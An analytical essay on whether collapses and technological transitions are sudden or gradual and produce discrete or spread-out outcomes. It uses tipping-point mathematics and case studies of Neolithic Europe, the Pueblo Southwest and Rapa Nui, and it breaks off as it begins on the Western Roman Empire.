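# Do Technological Transitions and Civilisational Collapses Produce Discrete Outcomes or Continuous Paths?

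## What it means for a change to be sudden or an outcome to be discrete

Scholars disagree about whether states end and technologies arrive suddenly or gradually. They also disagree about whether such changes leave societies in a few distinct end states or spread along a range. These old disputes now matter to arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because many people in that debate expect the outcome to be either very good or catastrophic, and both they and their critics look to history for support.

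The philosopher Nick Bostrom has remarked that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, quotes this remark, calls a strict version of the view Dichotomy, and argues against it. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, describes something like this division. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and added that a good future is possible if the industry leaves its default path. A high probability of disaster does not by itself commit anyone to the two-category view. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone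 dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but a person could accept that figure and still expect the other half of futures to range from splendid to miserable.

Writers appeal to history on both sides of the question. *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of Guy Middleton's book *Understanding Collapse*, describes how the environmental writer Lester Brown used the salted fields of Sumer and the felled forests of the Maya as warnings that global civilisation could fall too. On the other side, The Week's *Future of generative AI* sets out utopian and dystopian forecasts and says the truth will probably lie somewhere in between, as it often has with new technology. Both appeals conflate several things that can vary independently.

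### Four questions to put to every case

A path is the course of some measured quantity, such as population or income, over time. It is abrupt if it contains a step change, meaning a change far larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same period.

An outcome is the state in which a society or a technology settles for a stated length of time. Each society has only one outcome, so to tell whether outcomes cluster, we need many cases, or at least a good argument about what else could have happened.

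Whether a sudden change produces a different outcome depends partly on whether it can be reversed, and how difficult that would be. If a town burns down and is rebuilt within ten years, its path was abrupt, but the outcome barely changed.

Whether a change looks sudden can depend on whether we examine one institution, one society, or the world. Mesopotamian states rose and fell over many centuries, but people went on writing in cuneiform until perhaps the third century AD. If cuneiform is a fair index of Mesopotamian civilisation, that civilisation faded slowly, even though the record of any single dynasty contains sharp breaks.

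Whether a change looks sudden can depend on how it is measured, as an invented example shows. A river port has 10,000 inhabitants and loses 2% of them every year for thirty years, which leaves about 5,450, and no year stands out. If the law allows a town council only in places with at least 8,000 people, the port loses its council in the twelfth year, when its population falls from 8,007 to 7,847. A measure of self-government would therefore show a sudden step. A historian who has only two censuses, thirty years apart, sees the population nearly halve from one to the next. If thirty such ports start from different sizes, their councils close in different years, so the number of councils in the region falls gradually even though each closure is sudden.

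A collapse that took centuries can be reported as a single event. Middleton heard a radio report that drought had ended Maya civilisation around 1,100 years ago, then looked up the research and found that it described a complex process lasting two centuries.

### A slow cause with a sudden effect

A standard mathematical model of how steady pressure produces a jump is the fold bifurcation, also called the saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters which stable states a system has.

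A shallow lake gives the symbols something to stand for. Let x be the clarity of the water, on a scale where zero is the midpoint, and let r stand for outside conditions, falling as farms wash more fertiliser into the lake. Water plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets them grow. Algae cloud the water and shade the plants out. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, count such lakes among the best-studied candidates for two stable states, although ecologists still dispute some of the evidence. The simplest equation with this behaviour appears in the work of Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*:

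dx/dt = r + x − x³

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. The term x is self-reinforcing because it drives x away from zero faster the further x is from zero. The term −x³ opposes this movement, weakly when x is near zero and strongly when x is far from it.

The lake rests wherever dx/dt is zero. When r is 0, that happens at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. A small nudge away from 1 or −1 dies out, but a nudge away from 0 grows, so 0 acts as a watershed between a clear state and a murky one. Start in the clear state and lower r slowly. The equation then gives these values:

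| r | Resting value of x | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.83 |
| just below −0.385 | −1.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

For most of the change in r, x shrinks smoothly. When r reaches −√(4/27), about −0.385, the clear state has fallen to x = 0.577 and the watershed has risen to the same value. Both vanish there, and x falls to the only resting point left, at about −1.15, so the last 0.005 of the change in r moves x further than all the change before it.

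Returning r to its earlier values does not clear the lake. If r goes back to −0.30, where x used to settle at 0.79, x now settles at about −1.13. If r goes back to 0, x settles at −1. The murky state disappears only when r rises above +0.385, at which point x jumps to about +1.15. This is an example of hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than restoring the conditions under which it happened. Here, r has to rise 0.77 above the level at which the lake turned murky.

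Changing one sign removes all of these effects. The equation dx/dt = r − x − x³ has no self-reinforcing term and has exactly one resting point for every value of r. As r falls from 0 to −0.385, x moves gradually from 0 to about −0.34, and it returns along the same path when r rises again.

A historian who knew only the outside pressure on a society could not tell which of these equations described it better, because the equations differ in their feedback. Paige and colleagues cite a proof that a model with several interacting parts can have two stable states only if it contains a positive feedback loop, a closed chain of influences that amplifies a disturbance. Such a loop does not guarantee two stable states, so anyone who claims that a past society had them needs to explain what held it in each.

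The point at which the jump occurs also depends on quantities that nobody can measure from the remains of a kingdom. *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) gives a general formula for the critical value, √(4b³/27a), where b is the strength of the self-reinforcement and a is the strength of the brake. With b = 1, raising a from 1 to 4 halves the threshold to about 0.19. Ecologists, climate scientists and economists have all used this equation. In history it is mainly useful qualitatively, because it shows that a jump can happen without an equally large cause on the day.

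### Slower recovery as a warning sign

The last two columns of the table show critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a bifurcation. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, derive it from the same equation. Near a resting point, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at x = 1 to zero at x = 0.577, where the clear state vanishes. As recovery slows, each reading becomes more like the one before it, so the autocorrelation rises. New shocks also arrive before the old ones have died away, so the variance rises.

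In principle this allows a test without any knowledge of the mechanism, which is why archaeologists are interested in it. In practice the test has performed poorly even with good data. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, looked for the signs in temperature records from beehives. They found the expected trends, but these barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and a plain fall in average temperature did slightly better. In their simulations all the indicators reached statistical significance when the series ran for 10,000 days, which is too long to be of practical use to a beekeeper. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with many variables, some fast and some slow, the signs may emerge only very close to the bifurcation.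 An archaeological series with one reading every few decades provides much poorer data than the hive records.

In the bee colony models that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, the population declines gradually towards zero as the death rate of foraging bees rises, without the sudden drop of a fold bifurcation. Theory still predicts critical slowing down in these models, so rising autocorrelation does not prove that a jump is coming.

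### Three ways to tip

A bifurcation is only one cause of sudden change. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), written with the climate in mind, distinguishes three causes.

Bifurcation-induced tipping is the case just worked through, in which conditions drift past a critical level and the old state ceases to exist.

In noise-induced tipping, a system can change state while conditions stay fixed. With r held at 0 and the lake at x = 1, a storm that lowers x by more than 1 pushes it past the watershed at 0, and the lake ends up at −1 even though the clear state still exists and is still stable. At r = −0.30 the clear state is at 0.79 and the watershed at 0.34, so a push of just over 0.45 is enough. *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (2011) points out that an observer could easily attribute such a jump to noise alone when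 nearness to the fold made it possible. Historians face much the same difficulty when an invasion or a drought brings down a state that had been weakening for a century.

In rate-induced tipping, a system fails to keep up with a resting point that moves too fast. In the simplest version described by Ashwin and colleagues, the system trails the resting point by a gap equal to the point's speed divided by the system's recovery rate, and it tips if the gap exceeds some limit. With a recovery rate of 2 and a limit of 1, the system keeps up when the point moves at 1.5, because the gap is 0.75, but tips when the point moves at 2.5, because the gap is 1.25. The resting point still exists in both cases and may have moved the same distance. Ashwin and colleagues also show that this can happen in a system with a single stable state that attracts from every starting point. It is still unclear how common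 rate-induced tipping is, and *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) raises the question of whether it accounts for most tipping in nature.

The distinction limits how useful the warning signs are. Fang and colleagues explain that critical slowing down relies on an approximation that holds mainly for bifurcation-induced tipping and fails for the other kinds. A society could therefore collapse suddenly without showing any critical slowing down first.

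### Why speed and spread come apart

A sudden change does not imply that there are only two possible outcomes. The equation dx/dt = r − x − x³, which has a single equilibrium for each value of r, shows this. Suppose three societies start at x = 0, and an instant shock lowers r to −0.625 in the first, −2 in the second and −10 in the third. All three fall sharply at once, but they settle at x = −0.5, −1 and −2, and shocks of other sizes would produce every value in between.

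Even a true fold can leave a population at an intermediate outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, note that under the usual bell-shaped distribution of thresholds the model ends with either nobody or everybody taking part. They regard this as unrealistic, so they added people who always act and people who never will. In one set of simulations, 56% of the population was open to acting, and a person who was open but undecided joined once more than a fifth of their neighbours had. When fewer than about 5% of the population were committed from the start, the action did not spread beyond them. Above that level, it spread in an abrupt cascade that stopped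 near 56%. If the share open to acting differs from town to town, so does the level at which the cascade stops.

Gradual change also does not imply a single outcome. In the lake equation with r fixed at 0 and time measured in centuries, a society that starts at x = 0.1 takes three centuries to rise to 0.9, and a neighbour that starts at −0.1 takes as long to fall to −0.9. Neither moves by more than 0.004 in any year, so a chronicler in either place would see no sudden change, yet the two end up far apart with no society in between.

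Enough such societies would form a bimodal distribution, one with two peaks and few cases between them. Ecologists often treat two peaks as evidence of two stable states, an inference that is disputed in the case of tropical tree cover. Satellite data show that land in tropical regions with middling rainfall tends to be either savanna or closed forest. Paige and colleagues favour a feedback explanation, in which fire keeps savanna open while dense forest suppresses the grass that carries fire. Critics reply that differences in the local environment could produce the same peaks. The inference also assumes that each patch has had time to settle, which is doubtful for slow systems. The same objections would apply to a cluster of rich countries and a cluster of poor ones, because the countries may have started with different endowments or some may still be changing.

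An absorbing state, such as extinction, is one that a system never leaves once it has entered it. A hive with no bees left cannot produce more. In the colony models the decline to that point is gradual, so a smooth path can end where no recovery is possible. Hysteresis is milder, since the murky lake will clear if someone spends enough on restoring it. Forethought lists a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes among the possible existential catastrophes. Extinction is clearly permanent, but whether any regime could be is an empirical question.

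### What counts as a collapse

Scholars disagree about what must be lost for a society to collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose 1988 book Middleton considers probably still the most cited on the subject, defines collapse as a political process, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The loss must take no more than a few decades, and the society must have held that level, or been moving towards it, for more than a generation or two. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire, and he calls slower losses decline. In 2005 Jared Diamond put population first, defining collapse as a drastic fall in population, complexity or both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He concedes that the line between decline and collapse is arbitrary. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse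 and why does it matter?*, object that a loss of complexity need not be bad, since most people would celebrate the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. They define collapse as a loss of the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of the population, and they expect it to be hard to reverse.

These definitions settle some questions before anyone looks at the evidence. If a collapse must by definition take only a few decades, every collapse on a list will be fast, so the list can't be used as evidence of how fast societies fall. By contrast, Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield define societal collapse as transformation on a large social or spatial scale with long-term effects, and set no time limit. Middleton asks whether the founding of the Roman Empire, or votes for women in Britain, would count as collapse under this definition.

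Disagreement over whether the Classic Maya collapsed can seem to be about facts when it is about the meaning of "collapse". Steel and colleagues observe that both sides accept that the class of divine kings was much diminished by the end of the period. One side points to the fall in population and calls it a collapse. The other says that only a class of warring kings fell, and that Maya society adapted. Under a political definition, the decline of the kings is enough to count as a collapse. Under the welfare definition, the answer depends on whether people starved or moved away in search of something better, and excavation can provide some evidence on this. Scale also matters, since single kingdoms could have fallen within a few decades while the region as a whole took two centuries.

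Archaeologists guard against some of this confusion by distinguishing between state, society and civilisation, as George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee urged in 1988. Specifying what was lost each time the word "collapse" appears also helps. The Black Death, for example, was a demographic collapse, but the states of medieval Europe survived it.

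## Tests for tipping points in Neolithic Europe, the Pueblo Southwest and Rapa Nui

Researchers can look for critical slowing down in any long time series, including one built from dated charcoal or roof beams. Archaeologists have tried this with the first farmers of Europe and the ancestral Pueblo people of the American Southwest. On Rapa Nui (Easter Island), they disagree about a more basic question, whether the population fell at all before Europeans arrived. Collapse here means a large loss of population or, for the Pueblo people, the abandonment of settlements and customs. Much of the argument is about how to date the evidence.

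### How radiocarbon dates stand in for people

Farmers spread from western Anatolia through Europe between about 7000 and 3000 BC. With no censuses from the period, archaeologists estimate population size from radiocarbon dates. They assume that more people leave more sites, and that more sites yield more dates. John Rick introduced this assumption in 1987, and *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* states it explicitly.

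A laboratory measures the carbon-14 left in a piece of charcoal, seed or bone and calculates an age from it, usually with an error of a few decades. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so researchers convert that age into calendar years with a calibration curve. The conversion gives a spread of probability across many years, which is narrow where the curve is steep. Where the curve is flat, a single measurement may fit a century or more equally well. Researchers add together the spreads of all the dates from a region and use the total for each year as a measure of how many people lived there.

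Several things besides population can change that total. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* lists three biases that Rick identified: people may leave more datable material without growing in number, some of the material decays, and archaeologists investigate some places and periods more than others. Calibration adds further errors. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, warn that steep stretches of the calibration curve can produce false spikes, which look like a boom followed by a bust. They say this is especially likely when researchers normalise the dates, rescaling every date's spread to the same total.

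Cemeteries offer an independent check on the summed dates, because a growing population has many children and so buries more of its young. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that the age structure of burials agreed with the summed dates, and both pointed to rapid growth when farming arrived. This is good evidence that the method captures large changes, but a test for warning signals needs more, because it relies on the small fluctuations around the trend.

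### Warning signals before Neolithic declines

The best-known dataset comes from a project led by Stephen Shennan at University College London. According to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, his team gathered more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates and grouped them into 12 subregions, with several in each of the British Isles, France, Germany and southern Scandinavia. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* records the team's conclusion that farming led to boom and bust in many regions, and that longer declines were common even where there was no dramatic bust.

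Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, asked whether Neolithic populations recovered more slowly from setbacks as their declines approached. They measured how autocorrelation and variance changed before each collapse in nine regional population series from between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. Both rose in seven of the nine. In the Paris Basin, according to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and then fell suddenly about 6,225 years ago. Warning signs appeared there 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, about 575 and 75 years before the fall.

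A rough calculation shows how often chance would produce a result of seven out of nine. It assumes that no region was slowing down, that each indicator was as likely to rise as to fall, and that the regions were independent. At least seven regions would then show both indicators rising about 9% of the time if the two indicators always moved together, and about 0.1% of the time if they moved independently. The true figure probably lies in between, but regions that share a calibration curve are not fully independent.

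Dating error could also produce the pattern. Each date is spread over decades or centuries, so one year's total resembles the next regardless of how the population changed, and the degree of resemblance varies with the slope of the calibration curve. Variance can also rise simply because there are more dates. If a population quadruples and leaves four times as many dates, the variance in the number of dates per decade also quadruples through chance alone. To test for such problems, Downey and colleagues simulated the effects of sampling, atmospheric variation, calibration error and the decay of old material, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the signals.

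To get a false-alarm rate, which the simulations do not supply, researchers would need to run the same test on regions where the population grew and did not fall. The beehive study had such a comparison, and the indicators did poorly. *Subsistence and population development* notes criticism that summed dates make it hard to tell a demographic signal from statistical noise, and uses a smoother estimate instead. Smoothing gives a more robust picture of booms and busts, but too much would remove the fluctuations that a test for slowing down needs.

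Even if the Neolithic signals are real, they do not show that farming societies had two stable states, because well-being can drop sharply without a fold. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle empty land and whose population grows at a steady, high rate for a long time. Everyone eats well while land is plentiful, but hunger sets in quickly once the population approaches what the land can feed. Growing populations have few ways to foresee this more than several generations ahead. The period of plenty in this model is not a stable state, because it lasts only until the land fills.

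The length of the declines is another reason for caution. *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis* dates rapid growth to roughly 4000 to 3600 BC and the subsequent decline to roughly 3600 to 3000 BC. The crash in the title therefore lasted about six hundred years, longer than the boom. Such declines also did not end farming. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes repeated regional booms and busts on top of a rising overall trend.

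Pollen confirms that some of the later declines were real and not artefacts of the radiocarbon record. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, and interprets this as a sign that people had abandoned fields and pastures. Forest also spread in southern Sweden, Denmark and northern Germany at various times in the late Neolithic. The Paris Basin decline came more than a thousand years after the one Downey and colleagues tested, so the earlier bust had not emptied the basin permanently.

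### A yearly record from Pueblo timber

The ecologist Marten Scheffer (2016) drew attention to the Neolithic result in *Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the Stone Age*. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on far better dates, which came from beams in settlements in the south-western United States. Where a beam's outermost ring survives, it gives the exact year the tree was felled. The researchers counted felled trees to measure building activity in each year over eight centuries, and also used tree rings to estimate how much of the area was fit for growing maize each year.

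Building clustered in the Basketmaker III and Pueblo I, II and III periods, which archaeologists had identified in 1927 from pottery and architecture. Between these periods, building dwindled, communities broke up, and people began to make different pots and live in different kinds of village. Scheffer and colleagues call these episodes transformations because most involved a change in how people lived more than a large loss of life.

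Their idea is that people keep to established customs partly because their neighbours do, and then abandon them together. In their model, A is the average attitude to change, from −1 (everyone content) to +1 (everyone wanting change), P is how serious people think their problems are, and c is the pressure to agree with others. Leaving out random shocks, each year's attitude depends on the last:

A(this year) = tanh(P + c × A(last year))

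The function tanh keeps A between −1 and 1. If c is 1.5 and P rises slowly from zero, A rises gradually from about −0.86 to −0.58, then jumps to about +0.92 when P passes about 0.21. If c is 0.5, so that people care less about what others think, A rises without a jump. The model therefore produces a jump only when conformity is strong. Scheffer and colleagues point out that archaeologists have described these societies as highly conformist, but nobody can measure c for the year 1100.

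To look for signs that such a jump was approaching, the researchers first removed the slow trend from each series of building activity. They then measured how closely each year resembled the one before, and how large the fluctuations were, within a 60-year window that they moved forward one year at a time. For the short early and late parts of Pueblo III, they used 20-year windows.

| Period | Autocorrelation and variance before the end | Conditions for maize at the end | Wealth and violence |
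|---|---|---|---|
| Basketmaker III | Both rose | Poor, though earlier, worse spells had passed without a transformation | No rise in violence reported |
| Pueblo I | Both rose | Poor, though earlier, worse spells had passed without a transformation | Wealth gaps peaked, then violence |
| Pueblo II | Both rose | Building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s | Wealth gaps peaked, then violence |
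| Early Pueblo III, to 1217 | Both rose | Unusually poor | Wealth gaps peaked, then violence |
| Late Pueblo III, to the late 1200s | Erratic | Better at first, then a strong downturn as building ended from the 1270s | Violence high towards the end of Pueblo III |

To estimate the probability that chance would produce such rises in autocorrelation, the researchers created 1,000 randomised versions of each series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. Combining the results across periods, they put this probability at 0.0038. This is evidence that autocorrelation rose in at least one period, but it is weaker evidence about each period taken alone, since some of the individual trends were not statistically convincing.

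Neighbouring 60-year windows share 59 of their years, so a period of 180 years contains only three that do not overlap, and an apparently smooth rise can rest on little independent information. The researchers applied the same windows to the randomised series, which corrects for much of this, and the result held when they varied the window and the smoothing. Shorter windows are noisier. The standard error of an autocorrelation near zero is about 0.22 with 20 yearly readings, against 0.13 with 60, so the erratic trends of late Pueblo III may reflect a shortage of data. The researchers also chose the start of each collapse by eye. Every period in the record ended in a transformation, so again there are no surviving periods in which to count false alarms.

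Scheffer and colleagues considered whether autocorrelation rose because people increasingly repeated out of habit what they had done the year before. They rejected this because the variance also rose, and because in most periods building tracked the maize-growing area more closely over time, although only one of those correlations was statistically significant. The closer tracking suggests another explanation. Building followed growing conditions averaged over about six years, and such an average changes slowly. If villages became more dependent on the harvest as they filled up, building would fluctuate more and each year would resemble the last more closely, even with no second stable state nearby. People in such villages would be more vulnerable to drought, but their difficulties could grow gradually.

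The evidence on wealth and violence does not come from the timber, so it provides a separate test. In south-western Colorado, differences in wealth between households peaked late in Pueblo I, late in Pueblo II and early in Pueblo III, and each peak preceded a peak in violence. This fits the view that pressure built up inside the villages over generations. But the peaks in violence also coincided with poor conditions for maize, which may have been the immediate cause. Conflict would worsen steadily under either a gradual model or one with a tipping point, so the violence supports the idea of growing fragility but does not prove that there was a tipping point.

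By the end of the thirteenth century, the whole remaining farming population of the Four Corners, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet, had left for the south and south-east. But Scheffer and colleagues found no clear warning before this final departure, and they attribute it to outside causes, including climate and pressure from other groups. According to *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, by about 1200 the climate had probably begun to reduce the number of farmers the Southwest could feed, when there were more of them than ever.

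### The same drought with two results

An earlier study, *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016), had found a warning before the same departure using a different measure. It compared Mesa Verde, in the north of the region, with Zuni, further south. The researchers had the locations and sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings from archaeological surveys, but the time steps were too coarse to calculate autocorrelation. They therefore measured how much settlements differed in size at each step, and used the size of public buildings to track religious and political institutions.

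Settlement sizes became more varied in both places before the changes of the late 1200s. At Mesa Verde, public buildings also became more varied, which Spielmann and colleagues take as a sign that people disagreed about how to organise their communities. Villagers built towers and walls, and some settlements show direct evidence of violence. Perhaps 20,000 people in the core area, and probably well over 25,000 in the region, then left. Their descendants never returned to live there year-round, although the land could still have supported some farmers.

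At Zuni, between about 1260 and 1300, the entire population moved from small scattered dwellings into planned towns of about 200 to 1,500 rooms. The move took about a generation, as fast as the departure from Mesa Verde. Archaeologists found no sign of violence beforehand, and the variety of public buildings did not increase in the same way. People have lived in the Zuni region ever since.

Variation in settlement size would have given a warning in both places, so the measure may detect that a big change is coming without distinguishing a reorganisation from an abandonment. Spielmann and colleagues credit Zuni's institutions with managing the change. That may be right, but the drought was also milder at Zuni, where warmer, drier conditions opened new upland fields, while newcomers crowded the good land at Mesa Verde. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the institutions from that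 of the land.

### Rapa Nui and the overshoot model

Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse* made Rapa Nui the most famous example of a society that ruined itself. In this account, the islanders felled their palm forest to clear fields and move their giant stone statues, the soil washed away, food ran short, and the population fell amid fighting before the first Dutch ship arrived in 1722. The conventional date for the collapse is about 1680. The account is in large part an attempt to explain how an island where European visitors saw at most a few thousand people could have produced hundreds of statues.

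The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor showed in 1998 how a simple model could produce such a history. Let S be the stock of forest and soil and L the number of people, with time in decades:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − hLS

dL/dt = L(−m + fhS)

The forest regrows at a rate r and can reach at most K. Each person harvests hS, where S is the remaining forest, so harvests fall as the forest shrinks. Without a harvest the population would shrink at the rate m, and f converts harvested food into additional births. Brander and Taylor set r at 0.04, K at 12,000, h at 0.000004, m at 0.1 and f at 4, and started with 40 settlers in AD 400.

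At first the forest is full and the population grows by about 9% a decade. Growth stops when the forest stock falls to m/fh, or 6,250, a little over half of the original. This happens around AD 1200, when there are about 10,000 people, but a forest of that size can sustain the harvest of only about 4,800 people. The forest keeps shrinking, so births fall below deaths, and by 1722 fewer than 4,000 people remain.

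In the model, the population collapses without crossing a tipping point. There is only one equilibrium at which both people and forest survive, and the population approaches it through ever smaller swings. The population overshoots because the palms grow back slowly. If the forest regrew at more than about 70% a decade, the swings would disappear.

Archaeologists have since revised the settlement date, and now put the arrival of Polynesian voyagers in the twelfth or thirteenth century. If the same equations start in 1200 with all the other numbers unchanged, the population in 1722 is about 3,700 and still growing, which fits what Europeans saw. But the model then leaves almost nine-tenths of the forest standing, when little of it actually remained. Something else must have cleared the palms faster, and the Pacific rat, which the settlers brought and which ate palm seeds, probably contributed.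 The model is still useful for showing how overshoot works, but its original timetable no longer matches the island's history.

### Did the population fall before 1722?

In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, Lima and colleagues (2020) argue directly that Rapa Nui society collapsed. They summed 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites and identified population declines in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. The curve best fitted a model in which the loss of palms and a drier climate both reduced the number of people the island could support. They describe several declines, each lasting for generations, rather than the single catastrophe in Diamond's account.

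DiNapoli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used only radiocarbon dates from houses or food production, 201 in total from 47 locations. They tested four models of population growth towards a limit. The limit was fixed in one model and varied with forest cover, climate or both in the others. For each model they tried 250,000 combinations of settings, simulated the radiocarbon dates that the resulting population would have left, calibrated those dates with the same errors as the real ones, and kept the 1,000 combinations that came closest to the actual record. In every model the population grew until Europeans arrived. The dips in the observed curve all fell within the range that calibration and sampling alone would produce.

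They also explain why Lima and colleagues saw a fall. The calibration curve is steep between about 1375 and 1500, which tends to create a false peak in normalised dates, and the first supposed collapse is the drop after that peak. About 70 of the dates came from ceremonial sites, which may reflect monument building more than population, and the analysis treated one settlement at Anakena as about 15 separate sites.

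The criticism of the older analysis is strong, but the case for steady growth is somewhat weaker. DiNapoli and colleagues could not tell their four models apart, which they acknowledge may be because they had so few dates. If the dates cannot distinguish a climate effect from no effect, they could also fail to show a modest decline. The models also allow population to fall only because of forest or climate, so the researchers did not separately test a decline caused by war or disease. The dates do rule out, with some confidence, a crash large enough to be distinguished from noise.

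Other evidence supports the same conclusion. An earlier analysis of dates from statue platforms, also led by DiNapoli, found no break in monument building before Europeans arrived in 1722, and later research found that building continued afterwards. DiNapoli and colleagues report that the forest disappeared slowly and that islanders turned cleared land into rock gardens, where a layer of broken stone protected the soil and improved harvests.

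The size of those gardens helps to determine how many people the island could have fed. A simulation by Puleston and others had put the maximum at about 3,500 people if the soil contained little usable nitrogen and about 17,500 if it contained plenty. A population near the higher figure would have had to fall greatly before 1722. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues mapped the gardens with infrared satellite images and found about 0.76 square kilometres, compared with earlier estimates of about 4 to 21. They calculated that the gardens, together with fish and other crops, could have fed about 3,000 people. Some of the same archaeologists worked on the monument dates, the population models and the garden survey, so these results are not fully independent, though each uses a different kind of data.

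Another team used genetics to test whether Rapa Nui's population collapsed. A severe crash makes later generations more genetically alike, because they all descend from the few survivors. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) examined the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. The geneticists found no sign of a crash in the 1600s and concluded that the population had grown from a small founding group until the 1860s. A brief or mild decline might not be detectable in the genomes, so they are stronger evidence against a severe collapse than against a smaller one.

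Defenders of an earlier crisis can still point to droughts. Sediments in the crater lake of Rano Raraku have gaps between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, and the palaeoecologist Valentí Rull has argued that people stopped building monuments and moved from the coast to another crater lake, Rano Kau. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that most of their dates come from the coast and show no drop in activity there, and that the islanders could drink groundwater that emerged along the shore. Local hardship and movement remain possible, but the evidence for an island-wide loss of population before 1722 is now poor.

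### The fall that did happen

Written records describe a catastrophe in the nineteenth century. European visitors had already killed people on the island and brought diseases to which the islanders had no resistance. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the population, according to *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*. International condemnation forced the return of some captives, but only a few reached home. Smallpox then spread through the island, and the population fell to an estimated 110.

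If about 3,000 people lived on Rapa Nui before the raids and the epidemic, the population fell by 96%. This decline took years, whereas the Neolithic declines took centuries, and its causes came from outside. An archaeologist with only radiocarbon dates could easily miss it, because an error of a few decades on each date would make the raids and the epidemic appear spread over the whole century.

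### What the three societies show on the four questions

The three regions differ in how abruptly they changed. Neolithic populations fell over periods ranging from generations to several centuries. Pueblo building dropped within years or decades, and the Zuni towns replaced scattered villages within a generation. The only well-documented step change on Rapa Nui occurred in the 1860s.

Most of the outcomes in these three cases were intermediate between survival and ruin. In Neolithic Europe, regional populations fell but farming continued. The people who left Mesa Verde joined or founded communities elsewhere, while those at Zuni stayed and reorganised. The Rapanui lost nearly all their people, and then their independence when Chile annexed the island in 1888, but their descendants live there today. Three societies are too few, however, to show the shape of a distribution.

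The declines often reversed, but only partly. Neolithic populations grew again, sometimes after centuries. The land at Mesa Verde became usable again, but the farmers did not return. This resembles hysteresis, though the attraction of their new homes could have kept them away even if Mesa Verde had crossed no threshold. Rapa Nui's population recovered, but not the knowledge that died with the people who were taken to Peru or killed by smallpox.

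Geographic scale makes the most difference in the Southwest, where a valley could lose its whole population while Pueblo society continued a few hundred kilometres away. In Neolithic Europe the choice of measure matters more, because a curve of summed radiocarbon dates can make one long decline look like several jumps, or a sudden decline look gradual. Only the tree-ring dates from Pueblo timbers are precise enough to distinguish a decline over ten years from one over a hundred, and even these count trees rather than people.

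## The end of the Western Roman Empire

The Roman Empire left laws, letters, coins and inscriptions as well as potsherds, so historians can date many events of its last century in the West to the year. They still disagree about whether the Western Empire collapsed, and the answer depends heavily on what they measure, in which province, and over how long.

### From the Danube crossing to the Arab conquests

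In 376, Goths fleeing the Huns crossed the Danube into the empire, and two years later they killed the emperor Valens in battle at Adrianople. From 395, one emperor ruled the West and another ruled the East from Constantinople. Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine around the end of 406. The Goths sacked Rome in 410, and Roman government in Britain ended at about the same time. In 439, the Vandals took Carthage and gained control of the richest provinces of the West. A large expedition to retake them failed in 468. In 476, the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to live in Italy, though a rival claimant held out in Dalmatia until 480.

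The eastern emperor Justinian reconquered North Africa in 533–534, and his armies fought the Goths for Italy from 535 to 554. The Lombards invaded Italy in 568 and took much of it. Between the 630s and 698, Arab armies conquered Syria, Egypt and finally Carthage. A much smaller eastern state survived until the Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453, although crusaders held the city from 1204 to 1261.

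### How fast each measure fell

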